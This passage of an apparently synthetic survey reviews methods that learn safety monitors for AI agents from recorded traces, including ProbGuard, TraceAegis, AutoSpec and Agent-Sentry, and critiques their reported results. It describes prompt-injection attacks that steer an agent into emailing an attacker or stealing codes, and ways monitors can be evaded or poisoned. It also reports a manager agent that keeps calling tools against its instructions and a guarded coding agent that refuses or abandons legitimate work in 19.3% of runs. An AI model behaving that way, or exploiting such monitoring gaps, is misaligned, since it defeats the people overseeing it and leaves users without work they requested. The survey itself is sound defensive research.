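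In ProbGuard, a domain expert defines the unsafe states and the yes-or-no conditions that make up a state, such as "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". The expert also rules out impossible transitions, such as one from a collision to a successful arrival. ProbGuard learns only the transition probabilities from the traces. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions (16.85%) from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on.

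Unlike a k-tails machine, ProbGuard therefore raises an alarm when a run is likely to reach a state that a person has declared unsafe, even if the run looks ordinary. A strange run raises no alarm unless it is likely to reach one of those states.

While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will remain safe, given its current state. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. It can halt the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning contains the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that led to the prediction. The agent then reconsiders its plan, but it can ignore the warning. In one example, the probability was 0.86 and the threshold was 0.9, so the monitor warned the agent that it was about to leave the kitchen with the stove on.

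#### How many traces are enough?

An estimated probability is of little use without some idea of its error. Wang and Wei use bounds of the "probably approximately correct" type, which guarantee that an estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single probability p, such as the chance of a violation, the number of traces n must satisfy

n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) × [1/4 − (|1/2 − p̂| − 2ε/3)²],

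where p̂ is the estimate. The expression in square brackets is never more than 1/4. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the bound is therefore at most 200 × 3.69 × 0.25 = 184.4, so 185 traces are enough. That is the bottom of the range of 185 to 1,016 traces that Wang and Wei report for their driving experiments.

A stronger guarantee covers a whole family of properties at once, but it needs much more data. It requires a minimum number of visits to every state, calculated by dividing δ by the number of states and multiplying the bound by (1.1B)², where B measures how far small errors in single transitions can build up over a long run. An eight-state chain with B = 10 could need about 34,900 visits to each state. In the household experiments, B ranged from 1 to 481, and the estimated requirement ranged from 530 to 100,000 traces. In the driving experiments, B was between ten million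 and a hundred million because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps. Wang and Wei did not use the stronger guarantee there. They used plain proportions without smoothing, so a route to danger that never appeared in the training runs gets a probability of zero.

They then trained each driving model on 30 traces, far fewer than either bound requires, to find out whether the monitor would still be useful. By the formula above, 30 traces guarantee an error of at most about 0.25. If the estimated chance of staying safe is 0.5, the true chance could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, a range wider than the gaps between the thresholds they compared. Even with enough traces, the guarantee doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of abstract states.

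#### Driving

The driving system was Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. It contains no language model, so these results show how well the prediction method works for driving but not for AI agents. Seven scenarios each led to a traffic-rule violation or a collision. The table gives the average warning time in seconds, and the last row gives the share of safe drives on which the monitor raised an alarm.

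| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stopping for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Stopping for a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3. Avoiding a collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4. Stopping for a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5. Stopping for a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6. Avoiding a collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7. Stopping in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
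| False-positive rate | 0% | 75% | 100% |

ProbGuard warned before the violation in every scenario. But the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its alarms could not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. At θ = 0.3, the only usable threshold, ProbGuard warned more than six seconds ahead in four scenarios and less than a second ahead in the other three, including one warning only a hundredth of a second ahead.

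Wang and Wei compared these times with REDriver's, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. REDriver gave less warning at its lower thresholds, but at its highest threshold it warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two, and at the same time in two. The comparison doesn't include a false-positive rate for REDriver, so it doesn't establish which monitor is better.

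#### Household tasks

The household experiments did use a language model, GPT-4o mini, which controlled a simulated robot. This time Wang and Wei learned one model per task, again from 30 traces each.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
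| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warning the agent cut unsafe behavior by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold cut unsafe behavior by 93.60% but kept only about 18% of completion. The warning also led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting at θ = 0.5. These experiments have no separate false-positive rate, so the lost completions are the best available sign of how often the monitor interfered with harmless work.

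The robot in these tests made dangerous mistakes while trying to follow its instructions. A written warning works well on such an agent because it has no reason to ignore the warning. A hijacked or misaligned agent might ignore it, so the results for halting are more relevant to those agents.

ProbGuard took about 430 milliseconds to compute a probability from scratch. Because the model doesn't change during a run, ProbGuard can compute all the probabilities in advance, and looking one up took less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states. The number of possible states doubles with each added condition, though, so an agent with many tools could need far more states.

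### Learning the states too

ProbGuard depends on an expert to choose the conditions. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive them from the traces. It records variables at every tool call, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. It then builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about these variables, choosing at each branch the question whose answer best predicts which tool the agent will use next. Each leaf of the tree becomes a state. Developers still choose the variables, but they don't have to define the states.

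The system uses the same traces to estimate P(s, a, s′), the probability that using tool a in state s leads to state s′. It doesn't smooth these estimates, because a step that never occurred in the traces is itself a sign of an anomaly. A run's score is the sum of the logarithms of its steps' probabilities. Longer runs add more negative terms, so they score lower even if nothing is wrong. The system therefore compares runs at fixed points, such as after 10, 20 and 30 steps, and warns if a run's score is too many standard deviations below the average of earlier runs at the same point.

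This score can miss unusual tool choices, which matters for detecting hijacked agents. Each probability is conditional on the tool the agent chose, so it measures only how unusual the call's result is. In the email traces, a deletion followed only one in five reads. But whenever it did, the next state was the same, so the step has probability 1 and doesn't lower the score. The system would penalize the choice only if the agent had never made it in that state before.

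Koohestani and colleagues tested the monitor on a toy agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 normal traces from randomized file operations and another 1,000 with planted anomalies, such as extremely long runs, unbalanced reading and writing, and malformed file paths. The monitor detected runs with unusual lengths and runs with unbalanced reads and writes, but it also raised many false alarms about that balance. They attribute these to states that group together situations that ought to be separate. They plan for the system to split such states when they lead to a false conclusion, but had not yet built that step. They report no precision or recall. The anomalies were not attacks, so the test provides no evidence about prompt injection.

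*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the abstraction. It studies an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux computers. The agent's calls are free-form shell commands, so tool names alone would reveal almost nothing about its behavior. The language model reads all the runs on one computer, proposes categories for commands and their results, and merges categories that mean the same thing. It then assigns each step one category for the command and one for its result, which might be "checked privileges" and "found an exploitable setting".

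A learning algorithm called Alergia then turns the abstracted traces into a Markov chain. Like k-tails, it starts from a prefix tree and merges nodes, but it compares frequencies instead of sets of continuations. Suppose that runs reached two nodes n₁ and n₂ times and took a certain next step f₁ and f₂ times. In its original form, Alergia treats the nodes as compatible on that step if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

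Here α sets how strict the test is and is unrelated to smoothing. The nodes merge if they pass the test for every next step and the nodes that follow them also pass. With α = 0.05 and 20 visits to each node, frequencies must differ by more than 0.61 for the algorithm to keep the nodes apart. On the five email traces, the limit is above 1 for every pair of nodes, so no difference would be large enough. Alergia therefore needs many more traces than k-tails to find distinctions, but a single odd trace affects its result less.

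Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs on each of 12 computers and learned a separate chain for each computer. On one computer, once the agent had found a setting that let it take over the machine immediately, it did so in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. Someone reading a single trace would not notice this pattern. A chain can also be too large to read, so they reduced one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success.

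They also used the chains to guide weaker language models. A program followed the weaker model's progress through the chain and suggested one action at a time. With this help, a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts, up from 1, and an 8-billion-parameter model went from 3 successes to 17. These gains suggest that the chains contain real information about how the tasks are solved.

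Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did not test monitoring, which they mention only as future work. The guidance program already assigns categories to each new step and tracks the current state while the agent runs, which is much of what a monitor would have to do. But it relies on a chain learned from the same computer, and the experiments don't show whether a chain would fit a computer that the agent had never attacked. A monitor would also have a language model read command output to categorize it, and an attacker may have written some of that output.

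### Checking whether a chain fits

All these chains depend on the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) provides a way to check this assumption. The paper's program, TraceToChain, estimates how reliably an agent completes its task within a given number of steps. It clusters similar steps into states, counts and smooths the transitions, and adds two final states for success and failure.

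Before anyone uses the chain, the program runs two checks. One compares the predicted number of steps to success with the observed number. The other tests whether a model that uses the last two states predicts the traces better than one that uses only the current state, after a penalty for its extra parameters. The program rejects the chain if either check fails.

The second check is needed because the first can miss a wrong model. Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of traces in which the next step depended on the last two states. The comparison of completion times rejected none of them, while the comparison of models rejected all 15. Both checks accepted all 30 sets generated by an ordinary Markov chain. So a chain can predict well how long an agent will take and still be wrong about the order of its steps, which a monitor of tool calls depends on.

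In the main test, TraceToChain learned from 200 traces for each of seven simulated agent designs and predicted the success rates of 200 others. The largest error at any number of steps was 0.053. But the traces were synthetic and generated from Markov chains, so the test shows that the program can recover a chain where one exists, but not whether real agents behave like one. Tran-Truong and Le also did not test monitoring.

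Their check would still be useful to anyone building a monitor, because it needs only the traces the operator already has. Wang and Wei name the same assumption as a main threat to their results, since a state that leaves out part of the history can bias the estimated risk. They report no test of the assumption.

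## How are readable rules learned from traces?

A reviewer who wants to know why a state machine rejected a run has to follow the run from state to state. A single rule such as "every send has an earlier read" is easier to review, because a person can accept, correct or delete it without changing the rest of the specification. Researchers in process mining, a field that uses computer logs to reconstruct how organizations work, were learning such rules from business records well before anyone tried to learn them from AI agents.

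### Filling in templates

Declare, a common language for these rules, consists of templates such as "every b has an earlier a", "every a has a later b" and "no a has a later b", where a and b are blanks for activity names. A mining program fills the blanks with every pair of activities in the log and counts how often each resulting rule holds. The four email tools give 12 versions of each template. A log of sepsis cases in *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020) gives 3,424 possible rules.

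Each rule has an activator, the event that makes the rule apply. For "every send has an earlier read", the activator is a send, and the rule holds for that send if a read came before it. *Detection of statistically significant differences between process variants through declarative rules* (2021) defines confidence as the number of times a rule held divided by the number of times it applied. The table gives the confidence of six rules on the five email traces, and again after the operator adds a sixth trace, "read, send, delete".

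| Rule | Five traces | Six traces |
|---|---|---|
| Every send has an earlier read | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Every send has an earlier read or contacts call | 4/4 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Every delete has an earlier read | 1/1 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Every read has a later send | 4/5 = 0.80 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Every contacts call has a later send | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| No send has a later delete | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

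With a threshold of 0.9, the program keeps four of the six rules after five traces. It keeps the rule about "a read or contacts call" only if it has a template that allows two activities in one blank. Otherwise it tests the two tools separately, gets 0.75 and 0.50, and misses a pattern that holds in every run.

Suppose the sixth trace came from a hijacked agent that deleted the evidence. The confidence of "no send has a later delete" falls to 0.80, so the program drops the rule, and the monitor will accept the next attack of the same kind. A rule that held in all n earlier cases is kept after one exception only if n/(n + 1) is at least the threshold. That takes nine earlier cases for a threshold of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99.

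Confidence does not depend on how often a rule applied. "Every delete has an earlier read" scores 1.00 on the five traces, although they contain only one deletion. *Visual Drift Detection* multiplies the score by the share of traces in which the activator occurs, which would give 0.20 here. This removes accidental rules, but it also removes rules about rare actions such as deletions and payments, which an operator may care about most. *Visual Drift Detection* calls the multiplied score "confidence" and the original score "support", while other work uses "support" for the share of traces that never break the rule. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret unless the score it applies to is defined.

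*Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for the two directions of a rule. For read and send, its "coverage" corresponds to the share of sends with an earlier read (0.75), and its "confidence" to the share of reads with a later send (0.80). The direction matters because a monitor can check for an earlier read before it lets a message go out, but it can't detect that a later send is missing until the run ends.

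Experiments by Kekatos and colleagues also show why a miner has to keep runs apart. They mined network traffic from 21 receivers whose clocks all started at zero. When they merged the recordings on one timeline, the coverage of one rule rose by 79.9 percentage points, because events at one receiver seemed to explain events at another. Joining the five email runs into one log would be the same mistake. Every send would then have an earlier read somewhere in the log, and the rule's score would rise from 0.75 to 1.00.

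### Mining the runs of a team of agents

*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David) applied process mining to a small team of agents that does arithmetic. The team ran 290 times on the same problem, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. One agent was supposed to break the problem into steps, a calculator agent to call the arithmetic tools, and a manager agent only to delegate. The miner combined the agent's name and the tool's name into one symbol, so the map of the runs showed which agent made each call.

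In most runs, the manager called the arithmetic tools itself, against its instructions. Some runs also included a call to a tool for parentheses, because the language model had added parentheses to a problem that has none. A miner that keeps common patterns would have classified the manager's calls as normal. Fournier and colleagues recognized them as a fault by comparing the map with the agents' written instructions. They gave the manager an empty tool list, but it still called some tools and stopped only after they also made the instructions stricter.

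They also calculated how many runs a miner needs. If an agent takes a certain branch in a share p of runs, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, n must be at least 299 for this chance to be below 5%. Only 122 of the 290 runs reached the branching point that Fournier and colleagues examined, so they would have needed about 418 more runs for 299 to reach it. This was for one fixed problem, and an assistant that receives varied requests would presumably need many more.

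### TraceAegis

Templates apply only to tool names, whereas TraceAegis also uses the content of calls. Liu and colleagues derive its rules from past normal runs in three steps.

1. The program sorts the tools into levels. A tool's level is at first the earliest position at which it appears in any run, and the program then moves tools to earlier levels until every run is consistent. In the clinic example, two tools that process symptoms always come first and second. The orthopedics and psychiatry tools can follow in either order, so both go on the third level.
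2. It cuts each run into units with one tool per level. A run that consults orthopedics and then psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
3. A language model reads each unit, with its arguments and results, and writes down the conditions that led to the action, such as "knee pain" for orthopedics. It then merges the conditions of units that have the same tools. If another run sent a patient with arm pain to orthopedics, the merged rule covers both kinds of pain.

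In the structural check, the program cuts a new run into units and flags the run if any unit has not been seen before. If all the units are familiar, a language model does the semantic check by comparing their conditions with the learned ones. Two sets of conditions match if at least one condition in one set is similar in meaning to a condition in the other, even if there are extra conditions.

On the five email traces, the procedure puts read and contacts on the first level and send and delete on the second. The units are "read, send", "contacts, send" and "read, delete". The structural check flags a send on its own, but it passes "read, send, delete" because it splits this run into "read, send" and "read, delete", which are both familiar. Only the semantic check could still catch this run.

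One more recorded run can also undo the learned order. Suppose the assistant once answered two messages in turn, producing the run "read, send, read, send". Send would then move up to the first level alongside read, and the structural check would accept a send on its own. So TraceAegis suits agents that go through their stages in one direction, as both agents in its main test do.

#### Test results

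Liu and colleagues built these two agents and created the anomalies themselves. The clinic agent chooses among 18 departments, and the other agent routes purchase requests through the divisions of a car manufacturer. Each scenario has 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces contain an unfamiliar sequence of calls, with causes such as a request to search for sensitive files or an instruction planted in a tool's response. The other half have a familiar sequence but the wrong content. For example, the agent sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

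The baselines are language models that judge the traces without TraceAegis. The table compares their F1 scores with those of TraceAegis using the same models.

| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Procurement, model alone | Procurement, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
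| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

The paper's headline scores of 0.93 and 0.96 match its DeepSeek-V3 results, but its introduction swaps the scenarios they belong to. The detailed scores imply that TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 raised about 10 false alarms on 300 benign clinic runs and about 21 on 300 benign procurement runs.

In the procurement scenario, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every language model. It caught 130 of the 150 runs with wrong content when using DeepSeek-V3, but only 64 when using Gemma. The constructed anomalies may be easier to spot than real ones. In the clinic data, benign runs averaged 4.67 calls, unfamiliar sequences 3.41, and runs with wrong content 6.63, so a program that only counted calls might have caught some of the anomalies.

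Liu and colleagues also tested the system on the clinic data with parts removed. Without the levels, F1 with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.965 to 0.756. In one example, the conditions for visits to gynecology, gastroenterology and oncology merged into one confused rule. Without the learned conditions, F1 was still 0.908 and recall was 0.917. This is hard to explain, because half of the abnormal runs have a familiar sequence. The reduced version must have checked the content in some other way, which Liu and colleagues don't describe.

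TraceAegis was also tested inside a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The company's testers planted a payload in a configuration file that the agent would fetch. In one attack, this made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such crafted sequences. This is a recall of 94.3%, which Liu and colleagues call "accuracy". They give no false-positive rate for this test. They also found 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses.

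### Learning from labeled runs

A miner with examples of bad runs can look for rules that separate them from good ones. *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* (2021) looks for a small set of Declare rules such that every normal trace satisfies all of them and every deviant trace breaks at least one. Suppose the operator labels the five email traces as normal and "read, send, delete" as deviant. The rule "no delete comes anywhere after a send" separates them, and so does "every delete comes directly after a read". One more normal trace, "read, contacts, delete", would eliminate the second rule, because its delete doesn't come directly after the read.

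The method assumes that no trace is in both groups, so it can't learn from the "read, send" trace in which the send went to an attacker, because that trace looks the same as a normal one.

### Repairing expert rules with AutoSpec

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules that experts have already written. It also requires traces labeled safe or unsafe and a list of predicates. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about one event in a trace, such as "does this command delete files?" Each of the two test domains has between 16 and 24 predicates. AutoSpec then repeats four steps.

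1. It runs the current rules on the labeled traces and collects the false alarms and the misses.
2. A program for inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, looks for the simplest combination of predicates that separates the misses from the false alarms.
3. AutoSpec turns these predicates into possible edits. An edit can add a condition, add an exception, drop a condition or add another rule.
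4. It scores each edited rule set on the labeled traces, mainly by F1, and keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules.

Here is one of the paper's examples with invented numbers. An expert has written a rule that flags any command that deletes files. In the labeled traces, it catches eight of ten unsafe runs and raises six false alarms, for an F1 of 0.67. Five of the false alarms come from runs that only delete temporary files. AutoSpec finds that the predicate "is a temporary file" is true of these five and of none of the unsafe runs, so it adds an exception:

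flag if (deletes files) and not (is a temporary file).

One false alarm remains, and F1 rises to 0.84. The two missed runs use a different command, shutil.rmtree, which deletes a whole folder. In the next round, AutoSpec adds a rule for that command, catches both runs and reaches an F1 of 0.95.

Exceptions can also let attacks through. For example, a script might delete both a temporary file and a user's security keys. Depending on how the programmer wrote the predicate "is a temporary file", it may be true of the whole script, and then the rule doesn't fire. Traces in the coding tests had only 1.4 events on average, so a single event may well contain a whole script.

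Each rule applies to one event at a time, so a rule like "no delete comes after a send" is possible only if somebody writes a predicate that checks earlier events. Ma and colleagues leave rules about the order of events to future work.

#### Test results

Ma and colleagues used 291 traces, 191 from agents that run Python code and 100 from simulated household robots. The table compares AutoSpec with the original expert rules and with a language model that saw five labeled examples of each kind.

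| | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 31 | 1 |
| Code, language model | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0 | 12 |
| Code, AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2 | 0 |
| Robots, expert rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| Robots, language model | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 | 9 | 4 |
| Robots, AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

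The paper's claim of up to 94% fewer false alarms comes from the coding tests, where false alarms fell from 31 to 2. For the robots, they rose from zero to four, but AutoSpec caught 32 more unsafe runs. AutoSpec depended on inductive logic programming to choose predicates. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a simpler ranking of predicates, F1 on the code traces used for learning was only 0.20.

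Ma and colleagues describe the scores in the table as results on held-out traces, which AutoSpec had not learned from. But the robot results cover all 52 unsafe robot traces in the dataset, so AutoSpec must have learned from at least some of them. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which AutoSpec learned from 70% of the traces in each domain. AutoSpec's F1 on the other 30% was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The robot test had only about 30 traces, so one more miss would lower recall by more than five percentage points.

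The code results may also be too favorable because of how Ma and colleagues made the safe traces. They had a language model write harmless programs that resembled the unsafe ones, which should make false alarms more likely. But they also told it to write programs that would not trigger the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates, so this made the safe and unsafe traces easier to separate.

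Ten practitioners who had worked with machine-learning systems compared AutoSpec's rules with the language model's explanations of its decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the rules 4.97 for ease of understanding and the explanations 3.45. The gap was wider for how easy each approach was to modify (4.83 compared with 2.73) and for trust (4.80 compared with 2.77). These ratings are good evidence that people like the rules, but weaker evidence that people would notice a dangerous exception, because the practitioners saw the correct label for each trace and did not have to find a faulty rule.

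### Giving the rules to the agent

Learned rules can also go into an agent's instructions. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) turned 461 documented failures of coding agents into 15 guardrails. Each guardrail states when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions and what to do instead. For example, an agent fixing a bug should not change the test that exposed it, unless the task is to correct the test.

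Dai and Wang gave the guardrails to the coding agent Claude Code and tested it on 100 other tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad behavior. The share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it never did without the guardrails. Nothing enforces these guardrails, so a hijacked agent could ignore them, as it could ProbGuard's warnings.

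*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) revises an agent's rules together with its system prompt, tool policy and memory of past failures, and keeps a revision only if it passes checks for both safety and usefulness. On the benchmark that supplied the failures, the average attack success rate fell from 8.6% to 5.5%. Restoring the original rules while keeping the other revisions raised the rate to 6.4%, so the revised rules accounted for less than one percentage point of the drop.

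### What each method needs

| | Recorded runs | Labels | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template mining | Mostly normal | None | Templates and thresholds |
| TraceAegis | Normal, with arguments and results | None | Prompts for the language model |
| AutoSpec | Safe and unsafe | One per run | Initial rules and predicates |

Of these methods, TraceAegis depends most on clean recordings. Template mining can tolerate a few bad runs if a rule has enough good examples, but TraceAegis accepts any unit that appears even once in the recordings. If they include one hijacked run, its sequence of calls will pass the structural check, and adding more normal runs won't correct this.

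AutoSpec can learn from bad runs, but somebody has to label them. Ma and colleagues suggest using the decisions that users already make when an agent asks them to approve a tool call. Collecting these labels takes little extra work, but a user who approves calls out of habit will label some attacks as safe.

TraceAegis could catch the email to an attacker if its language model had learned a condition on recipients from past emails. But because one matching recipient is enough, an email to a regular customer that also copies the attacker might still pass. AutoSpec could learn to flag unknown recipients only if somebody had written a predicate for them and labeled at least one such email as unsafe.

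## What is gained by tracking where each argument came from?

The order of calls can't distinguish an ordinary "read, send" run from the theft of a security code, and a list of known addresses would also flag every new customer. The operator can also separate the two runs by provenance, the record of where each argument value came from. Suppose the operator compares three runs of the email assistant, each with a read and a send.

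| User's request | Source of the recipient's address | Should the email go out? |
|---|---|---|
| Send a summary of this message to an address that the user gives | The user's request | Yes |
| Answer this message | The message's sender field | Yes |
| Answer this message | An instruction planted in the message's body | No |

If the abstraction includes the source of the address, "send" splits into three symbols, one for each source. A monitor that has learned from normal runs will then raise an alarm when the address comes from a message's body, even though nobody has listed the attacker's address. Sending to a new customer raises no alarm if the user typed the address into the request. But if the record shows only that the address came from a read call, the monitor again can't tell the honest reply from the theft.

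Ordinary logs don't record where each argument came from. As the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, a log may show that an agent fetched a web page and later called an email tool, but not whether the recipient, subject or body came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

A monitor also has to account for what each argument is used for, because a source can be acceptable for one argument and not for another. In an example from *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not its recipient. The paper's monitor, PACT, therefore gives each argument a role, such as "target" or "content", and sets a minimum trust level for each role. When the agent combines several values, the result keeps all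 their sources and the lowest of their trust levels.

Fan and colleagues tested both ideas in controlled scenarios where the monitor had complete source information. The full system completed all the benign tasks and blocked all the attacks. Without roles, it completed 40% of the benign tasks. Without a memory of sources from earlier steps, it blocked 80% of the attacks, because planted content could pass through an intermediate tool call and lose its source label.

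### Agent-Sentry

People or programs write PACT's requirements in advance. *AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from recorded runs which combinations of calls and sources are acceptable. The first version appeared in March 2026, and a later revision replaced much of it. The revised system checks only actions, meaning calls that change something, such as sending or deleting. Calls that only retrieve information run unchecked.

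For each run, the system builds a provenance graph whose nodes are the user's request u and the tool calls c₁, …, cₙ. If the request or an earlier call cⱼ supplied an argument of cᵢ, an arrow labeled with the argument's name runs from that node to cᵢ. When the assistant sends a summary to an address that the user gave, the "recipient" arrow runs from u to the send, and the "body" arrow runs from the read to the send. In the theft, both arrows come from the read. If the system can't match an argument's source to any node, it labels the source "unknown" and treats it as hostile.

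The graph also shows how many untrusted sources a value has passed through. An argument has depth 0 if no untrusted retrieval supplied it. Otherwise its depth is one more than the greatest depth among the arguments of the retrieval that supplied it. Suppose an email names a file, and the assistant opens that file and copies an address from it. The file name has depth 1 and the address has depth 2. Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of 2 or more as a sign that an attacker is hiding where a value came from.

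Each action then goes through up to three layers.

1. A structural classifier allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. An allowlist checks the ambiguous actions and allows those whose sensitive values are both familiar and from a trusted source.
3. A language model judges the rest.

One of the classifier's two versions uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and describes each action with 17 numbers. These include the number of retrievals before the action, the share of its arguments that came from untrusted sources, and the number of sensitive arguments whose values are missing from the user's request. An argument counts as sensitive if its name is on a fixed list of 21, such as "recipient", "password" and "amount".

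The other version uses 11 hand-written detectors. Eight look for warning signs, such as a tool supplying an argument it never supplied in benign runs. Three look for reassuring signs, such as every sensitive value appearing word for word in the request. Each detector is unreliable by itself, so a program looks for combinations. A set of two or more warning signs becomes a rule for blocking if it occurs on enough attacks and on no benign action. A set of reassuring signs becomes a rule for allowing if it occurs on enough benign actions and on no attack.

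The allowlist records values from benign runs for 16 of the 21 sensitive arguments. It leaves out amounts, one-time passwords, web addresses and free text, which change too often to list. Such lists may be hard to avoid, since Dang (2026) found in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* that a monitor of learned call sequences still depended on exact lists of permitted values for its final protection.

The revised judge receives the user's request, the proposed action, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls and short excerpts from the untrusted data. It is instructed to consider what the data would normally contain, whether any passage gives orders to the agent, whether the argument's value came from such a passage, and whether the action serves the user's goal. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the judge should allow a payment to the account listed on the bill but block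 one to an account that appears only in an order to the agent. The revised judge can make this distinction, but it has to read text that an attacker may have written. The judge in the first version never saw retrieved text, so an attacker could not address it directly.

#### What it learns from attacks

Both versions of the classifier learn from labeled attacks as well as benign runs. XGBoost needs both to find a boundary between them, and the rule-mining program counts how often each combination occurs in each group. Only the allowlist uses benign runs alone. The judge has no training step here, but its instructions include worked examples of attacks. Agent-Sentry is therefore mainly a detector trained on labels, although Sequeira and colleagues present it as a way to bound an agent by its usual behavior. Its scores don't measure how well a monitor would do if it learned from normal traces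 alone.

The first version's results suggest why the attacks were needed. That version sorted patterns of calls and sources by whether they appeared only in benign runs, only in attacks, or in both. After it had processed every trace in the banking data, 61.56% of the traces followed a pattern found in both benign runs and attacks, and it passed all of those traces to its judge.

### A known contact as the attacker's target

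One of the test agents is an office assistant whose contacts include lily.white@gmail.com. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email Lily. In others, the user asks it to delete a calendar event, but an attacker has planted text instructing the agent to send Lily a message the attacker wrote.

Progent restricts tool calls with hand-written policies. Its policy must permit this address for the user to write to Lily, but permitting it also lets the attack succeed.

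In the attack, Lily's address comes from a tool's output instead of the user's request. Agent-Sentry's classifier marks the action as ambiguous because a sensitive value came from an untrusted source. The address is on the allowlist, but the second layer doesn't accept it from this source. The judge then reads the request, finds nothing about sending an email, and blocks the call.

The comparison with the user's request settled this case, though Sequeira and colleagues credit the result to provenance. Provenance only made the action suspicious enough to reach the judge. If the user had asked the agent to email everyone invited to a meeting, Lily's address would also have come from a tool's output, and the email would have been legitimate.

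### Test results

Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on two sets of traces from the same seven agents, which handle jobs such as banking, travel and shopping. The larger set is their own benchmark and has at least 5,000 benign traces per agent. The smaller set comes from the original tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer prompt injection benchmark, and has 126 benign traces in total. Both sets contain only runs in which the agent completed the user's task or the attacker achieved their goal.

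The table gives the share of benign traces that the system allowed, followed by the share of attacks that it blocked.

| Learned from | Tested on | XGBoost | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large benchmark | Other traces from the same benchmark | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| Large benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other traces from the same set | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
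| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same traces | Not reported | 95.1% / 94.3% |

On the large benchmark, Sequeira and colleagues kept all rewordings of a task on the same side of the train-test split, so the system was never tested on a reworded version of a task it had trained on. The XGBoost version had a false-positive rate of 3.6% on that benchmark. When they applied it to the AgentDojo and AgentDyn traces, the rate rose to 35.6%, although the agents, tools and surrounding data had not changed. This version still blocked about nine in ten attacks.

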